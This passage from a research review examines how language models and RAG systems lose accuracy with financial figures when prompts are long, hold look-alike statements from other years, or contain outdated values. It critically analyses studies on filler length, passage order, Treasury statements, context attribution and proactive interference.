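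The influence of the disclosure, in percentage points, with the filler placed before the company's material:

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B Base | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 4.7 | 1.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 10.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Inserting any paragraph shifts a model's output a little, so Liu and Liu also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company to measure this shift. For Qwen3.5 9B Base, their main model, the disclosure had no more effect than an irrelevant paragraph at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. But when they asked this model directly about the disclosed matter, it gave the right facts for all twelve companies at every length. It never reported the disclosure for filings that lacked it.

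In longer prompts, the model still usually recognized the worse of two disclosures, but severity had much less effect on its probability of selling. Liu and Liu wrote seven versions of each disclosure, from nearly harmless to near-default. At 2,000 tokens, the sell probability rose by 23 points from the mildest version to the worst, and at 128,000 tokens it rose by only 4. Given two versions, the model rated the worse one as worse 79% of the time at 128,000 tokens, down from 93% at 2,000.

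Stronger models kept responding to the disclosure in longer prompts. At 128,000 tokens, the 27B model responded about as much as the 9B model did at 2,000. A commercial model, qwen3.8-max, gave its judgment as a probability of default, which the disclosure raised by 6.06 points at 2,000 tokens and 3.15 at 128,000. With twelve companies, that decline could be due to chance. A cheaper commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also had trouble with the lookups. It found the facts for twelve companies at 2,000 tokens but only seven at 128,000.

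Liu and Liu checked the result on real disclosures, rather than ones they had written, by removing them from 20 actual filings. The 27B model could state the facts in all 20 complete filings. The disclosure raised its sell probability by 3.7 points in an excerpt of about 2,000 tokens, but by 0.0 points in the complete filing. The 3.7-point increase narrowly missed statistical significance, while the increase for the 16 disclosures that were clearly bad news was 4.2 points and significant. The 9B model did not react to the real disclosures even in the excerpts, so this check depends on one model.

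The study is partly reassuring about wrong figures, because the main model reported the amounts correctly in prompts of 128,000 tokens. But it failed at a later step, and a reader would not detect that failure by checking the quoted amounts against the filing.

### Reciting first and answering first

Du and colleagues tested a remedy for models that can find the evidence but then fail to use it. They had the model recite the relevant text, then started a new prompt that contained only the recitation and the problem. On mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays between the relevant text and the problem, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Its accuracy without filler was 70.6%, so the remedy recovered nearly nine-tenths of the loss. Recitation also raised accuracy by 5.6 points when there was no filler, so some of the benefit is unrelated to length.

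GPT-4o gained less on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a standard long-prompt test. Its largest gain was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4%, at 32,000 tokens on the harder task. On the easier task, it gained nothing at 128,000 tokens. Du and colleagues did not report RULER results for the open-weight models, because those models failed to retrieve the right text and the remedy then made their answers worse. This dependence on correct retrieval is the method's main weakness for figures. If the model recites last year's revenue by mistake, it cannot detect the error from the second prompt.

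Liu and Liu tried several remedies on Qwen3.5 9B Base, all with the same twelve companies. Influence is again in percentage points:

| Procedure | At 2,000 tokens | At 128,000 tokens | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 3.2 | 0.4 | 12% |
| Take notes section by section, decide from the notes | −0.1 | −0.1 | none to retain |
| Repeat the disclosure word for word before the decision | 0.2 | 1.3 | not meaningful |
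| Answer the lookup question first, then decide | 12.6 | 8.5 | 67% |

The notes failed because they left out the disclosure. The model copied revenue, expenses and cash from the start of each section until it ran out of its allotted space. Liu and Liu found the disclosure missing from the notes in all 24 cases they checked at 2,000 tokens, where the whole filing fitted in one section, and in 21 of 24 at 128,000 tokens. A RAG system that summarizes its passages before answering could lose a figure in the same way, although it might keep the figure if it sees the user's question when summarizing.

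In the successful procedure, the model first answers a direct question about the matter, including the amounts. The program then places this answer just before the investment question, with the filing still in the prompt. An answer that Liu and Liu wrote themselves worked equally well, so the model does not have to write it. On twelve complete filings with the disclosure inserted, the procedure produced an influence of 4.3 points, while direct reading had produced essentially none. Giving a commercial model extra reasoning time did not restore the influence at 128,000 tokens.

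The rise from 12% to 67% is hard to interpret. The 12% comes from an influence of 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from noise, and the 67% is relative to the remedy's own result at 2,000 tokens, where it quadrupled the disclosure's influence. Asking about a risk immediately before a decision draws attention to that risk at any length. At 128,000 tokens, the remedy gave the disclosure more than twice the weight it had in the short filing without the remedy. That could be too much, but the study has no measure of how much influence would be correct. The remedy also requires someone to know in advance what to ask about, which is easy when a user wants one company's revenue and much harder when the request is for general advice.

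Repeating the disclosure word for word did little in Liu and Liu's test, but recitation helped a lot in Du's. This is most likely because Du and colleagues discarded the long prompt, while Liu and Liu kept it. However, the tasks and models also differed, and neither team tested the other's version.

A simpler variant asks for the answer and the supporting line numbers in a single response. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tried this on newer models. It made no difference on an easy test where the models were already close to perfect. On a harder test, where the question shares few words with the evidence, Claude Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 points in prompts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, gained nothing. The published gains are consistent with 32 answers per length, which would make them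 three to six extra correct answers. The prompt that asked for line numbers also told the model to use only the context and to answer "NA" if the answer was missing, so the citations may not explain the whole gain.

### Lookups that survive and reasoning that doesn't

Du and colleagues and Liu and Liu both found models that could still repeat a fact when the prompt was too long for them to use it properly. Two other papers fit this pattern. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, fell from 57.5% to 30.5% as the context grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. On SQuAD, where a single stretch of text contains the answer, it fell only from 63.5% to 57.0%. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Adding a few hundred tokens of text shortened Qwen3.5 27B's written reasoning by 18%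 on average, and longer additions cut it by about half. In a test on 30 problems, accuracy dropped mainly on the medium and hard ones.

Which tasks models can still do in longer prompts depends on the model. Banerjee and colleagues hid two facts among unrelated single-sentence facts and asked questions that needed both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% correctly at every length tested, up to a million characters. These models therefore had little trouble combining two facts when nothing else in the prompt resembled the evidence.

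Longer prompts can also make lookups less accurate, as when Qwen3 Coder 480B lost 11 points on RIKER's single-document questions. Lookups in Liu and Liu's filing experiment were perfect, probably because the filler contained no second loan condition for the same company, whereas RIKER's prompts were full of similar records. Retrieved financial passages are more like RIKER's prompts, so the filing experiment's result is close to a best case.

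If a company tests a RAG system only on single figures, such as revenue in 2024, the system may pass at a prompt length where it would get a growth rate or a total wrong. Someone who sees a wrong total might also blame the search or a misread figure when the model has every input and could quote each one correctly.

### The number and order of passages in practice

A larger k also raises the chance of retrieving the right passage, which none of these experiments takes into account. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Bloomberg and the University of Michigan measured the net effect in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 11 models 1,500 general-knowledge questions, along with 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages retrieved by keyword or embedding search. They tried the passages in the search's original order, in reverse and shuffled.

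Cao and colleagues scored each model on the number of passages by how often it did at least as well with a given number as with every smaller number tried. All 11 models scored above 80%, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. They conclude that designers needn't worry much about how many passages to send, but warn that the remaining failures could matter in high-stakes uses.

The score is more lenient than it sounds. A question that a model gets wrong with 5 passages and again with 100 counts as a success, because the answer got no worse. Averages can also hide the failures, since extra passages fix some answers and spoil others. A user who got the right figure yesterday may get a wrong one after an engineer increases the number of passages, even if overall accuracy has improved. The questions came from general collections rather than financial tables, where neighbouring passages are much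 more alike. Whether trimming the list of passages helps depends on how well the search ranks them.

The models also scored above 80% for stability under reordering, which is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of a model's results across the three orders. If each answer is marked either right or wrong, a case where one result differs from the other two scores about 0.06, so an average of 90% means that reordering changed the outcome in roughly one case in ten.

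Newer models have shown much less sensitivity to document order than older work suggested. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used a document best at the beginning or end of the prompt, and that GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle. Li, Li and colleagues repeated the test with 20 documents and newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026). Most models still did slightly worse in the middle, but in English the gap between the best and worst positions was only 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 (about ten of the 500 questions at each position) and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, had a gap of 6.8 points, and DeepSeek-V4's gap grew to 6.2 in Arabic. Accuracy was more even across positions when the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering.

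Li and colleagues filled the other 19 places with randomly chosen documents, which are easier to dismiss than search results, so the gaps they measured may be smaller than those in RAG. But a search can put misleading passages in the favoured positions as well as the right one. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cuconasu and colleagues which found that, for this reason, position matters only marginally in realistic RAG. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, attribute the position effect to the kinds of recall that training rewards rather than to a loss of information in long prompts.

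## Treasury statements from the wrong year

Search results resemble the question and often one another, and few documents are more alike than one organization's financial statements for successive years. Most lines keep their names and the layout hardly changes, so often only the date separates the figure a user wants from last year's. Seekr, an American AI company, used such documents to test whether a model with the right statement in its prompt would still answer from another. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports that the company put 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements to two open-weight models. Their accuracy, in percent:

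| What the model received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Results of a search over all the statements (answered questions only) | 37.1 | 30.4 |

Both models were about two years old when the study appeared in November 2026. Newer models may do better, and Seekr did not claim that its error rates apply to other models or uses.

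Seekr also has a commercial interest in the study's conclusion. In a press release, Seekr (2026) promotes SeekrFlow, its platform for building and governing AI systems, and its products include a tool that traces answers to their sources. Ben Faircloth argues in the paper that an accuracy score can't show whether a model used the wrong source, which is also an argument for buying such a tool. Faircloth leads AI strategy and research at Seekr, according to Sugue, and the company's biography page, *Ben Faircloth*, describes the job as leading the solutions team for enterprise sales. This commercial interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and other researchers could run a similar test because the Treasury's statements are public.

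### Errors before and after the right statement arrives

Llama's accuracy fell by 57.9 points from the best condition to the worst. It lost 10 of those points with the correct statement still in the prompt, and the other 47.9 when a search had to find the statement. Qwen's accuracy fell by 62.1 points, 5 of them with the correct statement present. By this rough division, search accounts for 83% of Llama's loss and 92% of Qwen's. Seekr also concluded that most of the gap came from searches that selected the wrong record.

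The division is rough because the search condition counts only the questions that the models answered. Neither percentage can come from 80 answers, since 29 correct would be 36.3% and 30 would be 37.5%. If Seekr asked each question once, Llama's 37.1% fits 26 correct answers out of 70, 23 out of 62 or 13 out of 35. Llama would then have left at least 10 questions unanswered and got at most 26 of the 80 right, or 32.5%. Qwen would have got at most 24 right.

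Poor search also doesn't fully explain the errors in that condition. If the search returned only statements from the wrong years, the model should have abstained. Yet when Llama did answer, almost 63% of its answers were wrong. A better search would have prevented many of these errors, but so would a model that compared the date on the statement with the date in the question.

### Eight questions and four questions

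The drop in scores when the correct statement was present is the most relevant result for the effect of surplus text, but it comes from very few answers. Llama's score fell from 76 correct answers to 68, and Qwen's from 74 to 70.

If the two conditions had used separate random samples of 80 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 80],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. This gives about 4.7 points for either model. Llama's 10-point drop is 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Qwen's 5-point drop is only 1.1, which chance could easily produce.

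But the formula doesn't account for both conditions using the same questions. It allows for one sample happening to be harder than the other, which is impossible when the questions are identical. A paired comparison uses only the questions whose result changed. If the extra statements made no difference, a change from right to wrong would be as likely as a change from wrong to right.

If eight of Llama's answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, chance would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, only 0.8% of the time (2 × 0.5⁸). If all four questions that Llama first got wrong came right, then twelve others went wrong, and chance would produce a split at least that lopsided 7.7% of the time. Llama's drop is significant at the usual 5% level if no more than two answers improved, and a list of results by question would show whether that was the case.

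Even if four of Qwen's answers became wrong and none became right, the case that would best support a real drop, a result like that would arise by chance 12.5% of the time. No paired analysis of these 80 questions could therefore establish Qwen's drop without further evidence. Llama's drop adds a little support, but less than a second study would, because both models answered the same questions.

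### Tracing an answer to its year

A count of wrong answers also doesn't show why they were wrong. Seekr used source attribution to identify answers drawn from the wrong Treasury statement. *ContextCite* (2024) calls this task context attribution, which means identifying which pieces of the supplied text, if there are any, caused the model to write a given statement.

A program can test which source an answer depends on by removing sources and asking the question again. Suppose the prompt contains two annual reports from the invented company Alder, which give revenue of $412 million for 2023 and $457 million for 2024. A user asks for revenue in 2024, and the model answers $412 million. The answer stays the same when the program removes the 2024 report, but changes to $457 million when it restores that report and removes the 2023 one. The wrong answer therefore depended on the 2023 report,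 even though the prompt also contained the 2024 report.

Seekr's *Context attribution*, the manual for its own tool, describes this procedure. The tool examines each sentence of an answer separately and gives a source a higher influence score the more the sentence changes when that source is removed. Sugue does not say whether the study used this tool or another method.

A citation can't replace this test. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) point out in *ProvenAI* that a citation doesn't confirm that the source shaped the answer. They measure each document's influence by leaving it out, and assess citations separately. In the Alder example, the model could cite the 2024 report and still give the 2023 revenue.

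According to Seekr's manual, the scores from removing sources don't always establish a cause, and low scores for every source may mean the model answered from memory. Financial statements also complicate the test because they often print last year's figures beside this year's. If Alder's 2024 report repeated the $412 million for comparison, removing either report might leave the wrong answer unchanged, in which case both would get low scores. The model might also have read the wrong column of the right document.

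A text search can be enough to find the source of a figure copied directly from a statement. If $412 million appears only in the 2023 report, the search finds it without running the model again. Attribution is more useful for a growth rate or a total, which may not appear in any of the documents.

Sugue does not report how many of the wrong answers Seekr traced to another year. That number could be better evidence than the fall in accuracy. If all eight of Llama's additional errors matched the figure on the same line of a neighbouring statement, they would probably not be random misreadings, which would rarely produce that exact figure.

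### Biographies among essays, and among other biographies

Even a firmly established drop would not show that the similarity of the statements caused it. Adding statements from other years also meant a longer prompt and more documents, and Du and colleagues' padding tests showed that length alone can hurt a model's performance. To isolate the effect of similarity, Seekr would have needed another condition that surrounded the correct statement with the same amount of unrelated text.

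Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, using program-generated biographies of invented people. Each biography was about 105 tokens long and gave the person's date of birth, birthplace, hobby, university, subject and city of work. In the simplest version, every biography used the same sentence patterns. A 128,000-token prompt held about 1,250 biographies, and the model might have to find one person's hobby among them.

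Yang and colleagues then put the facts needed for each question among essays by Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, instead of among other biographies. They tested a version of Qwen2.5 7B built for very long prompts. When the question asked for one fact, the model did 7.9% worse among biographies than among essays. On harder questions that asked for more facts, the gap grew to 28.3% and then 88.9%.

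The largest gap overstates how often the model missed an individual fact. A question about several people counted as correct only if every fact was right, and the standard versions of the test require two, five or ten facts. A model that finds each fact 80% of the time, with independent errors, will find all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107). A moderate loss per fact can therefore cause a large drop in the score. The same arithmetic applies when a RAG system fills in a table of ten figures that must all be right.

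The comparison also doesn't show that the other biographies misled the model. Yang and colleagues suggest that a biography stands out among essays, which gives the model a shortcut to the right place and makes the task artificially easy. Levy and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since random Wikipedia paragraphs didn't hurt the larger models, although the difference for GPT-5 mini on MUDDLE was small. Whether the biographies misled the model or the essays helped it, a model reading several years of Treasury statements has no such shortcut.

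### More competing facts at the same length

Replacing biographies with essays changes the style and subject of nearly the whole prompt. Yang and colleagues made a narrower change in their test of distractor density, keeping the length and task fixed and varying the probability that the other biographies contained the same kind of fact as the answer. If the question is about age, a density of 20% means that about one in five of the other people has a stated age, and a density of 100% means that they all do.

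The same Qwen model became less accurate as density rose. The effect was stronger when it had to calculate the difference between two people's ages than when it had to find a fact in biographies written in the first person. Because the prompt did not get longer, length can't explain the decline. Yang and colleagues call the correlation strong, but the result comes from one 7B model on two tasks, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in other models.

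The age task is the closer match to financial documents because a higher density means more numbers of the same kind, each for a different person, just as each added Treasury statement brings another value for the same line. The position of the answer also mattered more in this task, and accuracy was lower when the ages were in the middle of the prompt.

Three of the smaller models that Yang and colleagues tested, including the ordinary version of Qwen2.5 7B, found dates of birth more reliably than any of the facts expressed in words. This doesn't show that models would be as reliable with financial statements, because the date of birth is the only number in these biographies, and a model that has found the right person can hardly pick the wrong number. A financial statement contains many amounts, so a model that has found the right document must still choose the right amount.

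### How often the period is wrong in company filings

The Treasury test was designed to expose confusion between years. In a more varied collection, a model can also confuse companies, pick the wrong line or misunderstand the question. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,500 questions based on 2,472 filings that 43 companies made with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2020 and 2025. A third of the questions follow one company over several years, another third compare companies, and the rest need only one passage.

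Jiang and colleagues gave 17 models the right passages and used three language models to grade the answers. On the multi-year questions, the best system, GPT-5 with web search, was fully correct 43.5% of the time and partly correct another 31.6%. Human experts were fully correct 85.9% of the time.

Wrong periods made up only 5.03% of the errors on these questions, though that was a larger share than on the other two kinds. Invented trends made up 8.43%. Misunderstanding the question was far more common, at 35.38%, and often meant summarizing each year instead of describing the change between them. The categories can overlap because the researchers kept every error label that any of the three judges assigned. For example, an answer that reverses two years can also describe a trend that never happened.

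This happened in one of their examples, a question about where a company earned its revenue. The correct percentages were 70 for 2022 and 65 for 2023, but the model swapped them, turning a fall into a rise. Removing one year's passage would not have been a sensible fix, because the question needed both years.

Search caused larger losses here too. The table below gives the percentage of fully correct answers. The "search" columns show the best result from five search methods.

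| Model | One passage, supplied | One passage, search | Several years, supplied | Several years, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.96 | 26.20 | 43.52 | 18.80 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.92 | 23.80 | 19.72 | 5.60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18.12 | 8.20 | 8.24 | 1.60 |
| Fin-R1 (trained for finance) | 57.48 | 10.80 | 9.72 | 3.00 |

The columns are not perfectly comparable. Jiang and colleagues used all 2,500 questions of each kind when they supplied the passages but samples of 500 when the models had to search, and GPT-5 could also search the web when it had the right passages. Still, every model lost more than a third of its correct answers on both kinds of question. Fin-RATE also has no condition that adds other years' passages to a complete set of the right ones, so the comparison can't isolate the harm look-alikes do after a successful search, which Seekr tried to measure with its middle condition.

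Some of the search failures involved the wrong year. On multi-year questions, the search ranked the right passage below third in 7.64% of cases. In another 4.96%, a right passage reached the top three but made up at most a fifth of the text supplied. Jiang and colleagues attribute these failures to similar paragraphs from other years, which outranked the right passage or surrounded it. Keyword search found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for an embedding search.

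More recent agents, which do several steps of research before answering, make few errors of this kind. *NumTrace* (2026) audits numerical claims by agents based on Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models. Each agent answered 540 questions about financial filings. The audit checks each value separately from the agent's description of it. About 2% of the scored claims had the wrong value. On questions about financial statements, three agents gave a correct number with the wrong description in 0.7% to 5.4% of their scored claims, an error *NumTrace* calls "right number, wrong account".

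Across the whole audit, 13% of those mislabeled numbers had the wrong period, 64% had the wrong financial concept, and 12% had the wrong entity or scope. Fin-RATE's 5.03% is a share of all errors, including misunderstood questions and invented trends, so it is not comparable with the 13%. Neither figure is a guide to what would happen with a collection like Seekr's, where every document comes from the same source and the year is the main thing left to confuse.

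One of the few wrong values in NumTrace came from a superseded source. Checking the year may miss such an error, because an original filing and its correction can cover the same period.

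## Many values under one label

A prompt that holds several years of a company's statements contains several amounts labeled "revenue", and usually only one of them answers the question. Psychologists have long studied a similar problem in people, called proactive interference, in which having learned earlier items for a cue makes the latest one harder to recall. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts the psychologists' experiment into PI-LLM, a test for language models.

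Wang and Sun explain the task with a series of blood-pressure readings: 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. A model that has to give the latest reading should answer 125, and the two earlier readings are distractors. The prompts in the experiment were much longer, each containing a stream of updates to 46 labels, such as "visual art", "tools" and "landform", with between 3 and 400 values per label. Wang and Sun shuffled the updates so that no label came twice in a row. The model then had to give the current value of all 46 labels, and its score was the share it got right.

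### An equal loss with each doubling

Accuracy fell roughly log-linearly as the number of values per label grew. In a log-linear decline, accuracy drops by the same number of points each time the number of values doubles. In this invented example, each doubling costs 10 points:

| Values per label | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%), invented | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 | 25 |

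The formula for this example is accuracy = 95 − 10 × log₂(n / 3), where n is the number of values per label. Accuracy drops by 10 points when n goes from 3 to 6, and by the same amount when it goes from 192 to 384, so one extra value lowers accuracy far more in a short series than in a long one.

In the real test, the medium-sized and large models started with perfect accuracy. At 400 values per label, all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to 0%, while the large ones still did fairly well. A RAG prompt rarely holds hundreds of values for the same line item, so the results at the low end of the range are more relevant.

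When the updates came in strict sequence instead of shuffled, the models' accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold and then dropped abruptly to almost zero. The threshold was higher for larger models of the same family. A company that tested a model just below its threshold would not detect this failure.

### Old values in place of the latest

Most wrong answers were earlier values of the same label. With few values per label, the wrong answer was usually a value from just before the last update. With more values, models gave ones from further back. Fabricated values, which had never appeared in the prompt, became common only at the highest counts, where models also increasingly gave no value at all.

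Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, repeated the test on 39 models with up to 300 values per label. Average accuracy fell from 94% at 3 values to 3% at 300. They also classified 9,753 wrong answers from a larger group of 54 models. Of these answers, 42.5% gave no value and 56.1% gave an earlier value of the right label. About 97% of the wrong answers that contained a value gave a real but outdated one. Only 0.2% of all the wrong answers gave a value absent from the prompt, so the rise in fabrication that Wang and Sun saw did not recur.

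### The same length with fewer questions

A prompt with more values per label is also longer, so Wang and Sun ran a control that kept the length constant. Every prompt had 46 labels with 125 values each (or 350 in a second series), and they varied only the number of labels the model was asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two labels and got less than 5% right when asked about all 46.

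Neither length nor the number of old values per label can explain that drop, because both stayed the same. The control shows that asking for many values at once makes each one less reliable. It doesn't show how much harm old values do at a fixed length.

A companion experiment, which is more informative about length, used prompts containing only the labels that the model had to report. With 125 values per label, a prompt for five labels held 625 updates, while the constant-length prompt held 5,750, about nine times as many. When the model had to report the same number of labels, accuracy was nearly the same with both kinds of prompt, so the updates to other labels did little harm.

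Longer values hurt accuracy even more. Wang and Sun joined several words into one value, such as "AppleOrangeBanana", and gave each label 20 values. With ten words per value, every model scored below 40%, and with forty words most scored close to zero. They attribute this to the same limited capacity that old values use up. Part of the drop may have a simpler cause. The model had to reproduce the whole string, so small chances of error add up over the words, as they did over the facts in Yang and colleagues' harder questions. Few figures in a filing are nearly as long as these strings.

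### Model size and context window

Wang and Sun compared 30 models by size class and context window, the longest prompt that a model accepts. Larger models were better at picking out the latest of several values despite interference from the earlier ones (p = 0.005), but the size of the context window made no detectable difference (p = 0.886). Size class and context window together explained 26% of the variation between models.

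Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relation with parameter count, which explained only 6% of the variation. This is weak evidence against Wang and Sun's result, because Chattaraj and Raj had to use estimates for the many models whose developers don't publish their sizes, and errors in those estimates would hide a real relation. For example, they list GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano at 2.5 trillion parameters each, although nano scored far worse than the other two.

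### Numbers in place of words

The main limit of PI-LLM here is that its values were words, so applying its results to medical or financial figures is an inference. The blood-pressure series is only an illustration. Numbers could be easier for a model than words, because it can't confuse them by meaning, or harder, because they look more alike.

In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) tested three small models, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5 mini, with prompts that updated one attribute of one person up to 96 times. Some attributes had words as values, such as mood or occupation, and others had whole numbers, such as a temperature or a stock price. Accuracy also declined with numbers, falling on average from about 100% to between 65% and 70%, though Qwen stayed above 90% through most of the range of updates.

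Numbers don't seem to have been harder than words for these models. Mistral, for example, was right only 44.0% of the time with 16 words. But Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati drew their numbers at random from 3 to 998, so successive values were usually far apart. Successive blood-pressure readings or annual revenues tend to be closer together, and the study doesn't show whether that makes them easier to confuse. The study also classifies wrong answers only for words.

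Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, fill that gap and also provide the control that PI-LLM lacks. They gave a variable a series of whole-number values and used unrelated lines to keep the prompt at a fixed length. Without old values, Qwen2.5 7B was nearly perfect at every length. With them, its accuracy in percent was:

| Old values | 20 lines | 40 lines | 80 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
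| 2 | 91 | 85 | 70 |
| 8 | 51 | 45 | 38 |

Prompts in the same column have the same length, so the loss of accuracy down a column comes from the old values. Accuracy also falls across each row, even though the number of old values stays the same. Extra lines did almost no harm on their own, but they made the competition between values worse. Du and colleagues did find harm from length alone, but they added up to 30,000 tokens of filler, and the prompts here were far shorter.

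Of the 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable and none was a number absent from the prompt. Guo and colleagues also collected 120 prompts that Qwen got wrong when the numbers shared a label but got right after the researchers renamed the variable in the earlier lines and left every number in place. They selected these pairs to study the model's internal workings, so the count doesn't measure how often renaming helps. But the quantity of numbers can't have been the problem in these cases, because it didn't change.

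### Stronger and newer models

Stronger models can handle more old values. In prompts of 320 lines with 64 old values, GPT-4o got 7 of 50 questions wrong, giving an old value each time. It made no errors when the prompts contained no old values. Guo and colleagues then tried 256 old values, using identifiers such as room and storage-bin codes instead of amounts. GPT-4o gave the current identifier in 3 of 36 cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasoned before answering, got all 36 right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34.

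GPT-5 did much worse in Chattaraj and Raj's test, scoring 99.2 on a scale that runs to about 188, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170.3. The most likely reason GPT-5 did worse here than in Guo and colleagues' test is that Guo and colleagues asked for one value at a time, while Chattaraj and Raj asked about many labels at once, which Wang and Sun's control had shown to be much harder.

Chattaraj and Raj conclude that reasoning doesn't help a model find the latest value, and Wang and Sun found a benefit in only one of four pairs of models. But some scores behind the later study's claim look odd. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o4-mini both scored 22.0, the score a model would get if it were always right with 3 values and always wrong with 10 or more. Interference normally builds up more gradually, so something else may have gone wrong, such as answers in an unexpected form.

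Frontier models still fail when they have to work out the latest value from a series of changes. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, then asked what a given slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though 9 of Opus's failures occurred because it reached the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final contents of the slots. The task is more like reconstructing a balance from a ledger than finding the most recent revenue figure, which these models would probably do easily.

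### Marking old values as old

Telling models which values no longer count helped little. Wang and Sun inserted instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the stream. At 100 values per label, this raised accuracy by less than 10 points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini worse. The remaining errors clustered on values just before the instruction, which the model had been told to forget. When a prompt first asked where the answer would be, models correctly replied that it was at the end but were no better at finding it.

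Wang and Sun got better results with a fake conversation. They inserted a made-up question about the current values and a made-up reply 120 updates before the end of the stream, then presented the remaining updates as a new request. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 values per label as it had with 30 to 45 without the fake conversation. The method requires a program that can identify where the outdated part ends, and such a program could leave the old values out instead.

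A single old value can cause errors even when the text clearly marks it as old. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) describes an experiment with 130 questions about current values. When the context gave only the current value, accuracy was 95.4% and one answer was outdated. When the context said that the value "was A; is now B", accuracy fell to 84.6% and 19 answers were outdated. Financial statements contain a similar pairing when they print last year's figure beside this year's.

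The position of the old value matters too, at least for weaker models. In dialogues about personal preferences, Guo and colleagues varied the distance between the question and a sentence that described an earlier choice as no longer current. Qwen2.5 7B gave an old value in 14.8% of cases when the sentence was far from the question and in 36.7% when it was near. GPT-4o never gave one in either position.

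### Does the sheer number of figures matter?

Interference involves values that share a label. The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that number density, meaning how many distinct numbers appear in a given amount of text, causes errors whatever the labels are.

An early comparison comes from Yu (2024), in *An Effective Framework to Help LLMs Handle Numeric-involved Long-context Tasks*. Yu gave Gemini 1.5 Flash questions about company reports, which the paper calls number-sparse, and about collections of student résumés, which it calls number-dense. A typical résumé question asks which student is the oldest. The percentages of correct answers were:

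| Method | Résumés | Reports, comparing | Reports, grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 6.0 | 31.2 | 54.4 |
| Examine each item first | 28.0 | 41.2 | 84.4 |
| Extract the values, then compute with code | 99.0 | 36.6 | 64.2 |

Density may not explain the low score on the résumés, because the two collections differ in almost every other way. The reports ran to between 40,000 and 200,000 tokens with at most five companies, while 300 résumés took up about 20,000 tokens. The labels "dense" and "sparse" are also misleading, because Yu counted the values a question requires, not the numbers in the text. A company report is full of numbers but counts as sparse because the question needs only a few of them.

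The 99.0% result is evidence against a simple density effect. In the method that produced it, small models read the résumés in pieces and copied out the values, and a program compared them. Each piece was as dense with numbers as the original text, yet the models still copied the values almost perfectly. The direct method more likely failed because it required the model to compare hundreds of values at once.

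Gavin, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *LongIns*, came closer to a test at fixed length. They combined many questions and answers into one prompt, with about a tenth of the answers wrong, and asked models to list the questions answered wrongly. Among prompts of equal length, most models did worse when the questions were shorter and therefore more numerous, though GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o still did well. But the study measured density in questions, not figures, and density varied with the type of question. Common-sense questions were the most densely packed and among the hardest. Models did well on questions that involved picking out names, which were nearly as dense, so density can't be the whole explanation.

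Two later tests have similar limits. *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025) relates errors on mathematics problems to the share of digits in the prompt. Errors rose by 92% for the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and by about 18% for GPT-5 between the least and most digit-heavy problems, but fell slightly for a Qwen model. Problems with more digits may simply involve harder arithmetic. *CogniLoad* (2025) uses logic puzzles that don't test figures, and varies the share of relevant statements while holding puzzle length fixed. Models did worst when between a quarter and a half of the statements were relevant, but the share made little difference in the longest puzzles.

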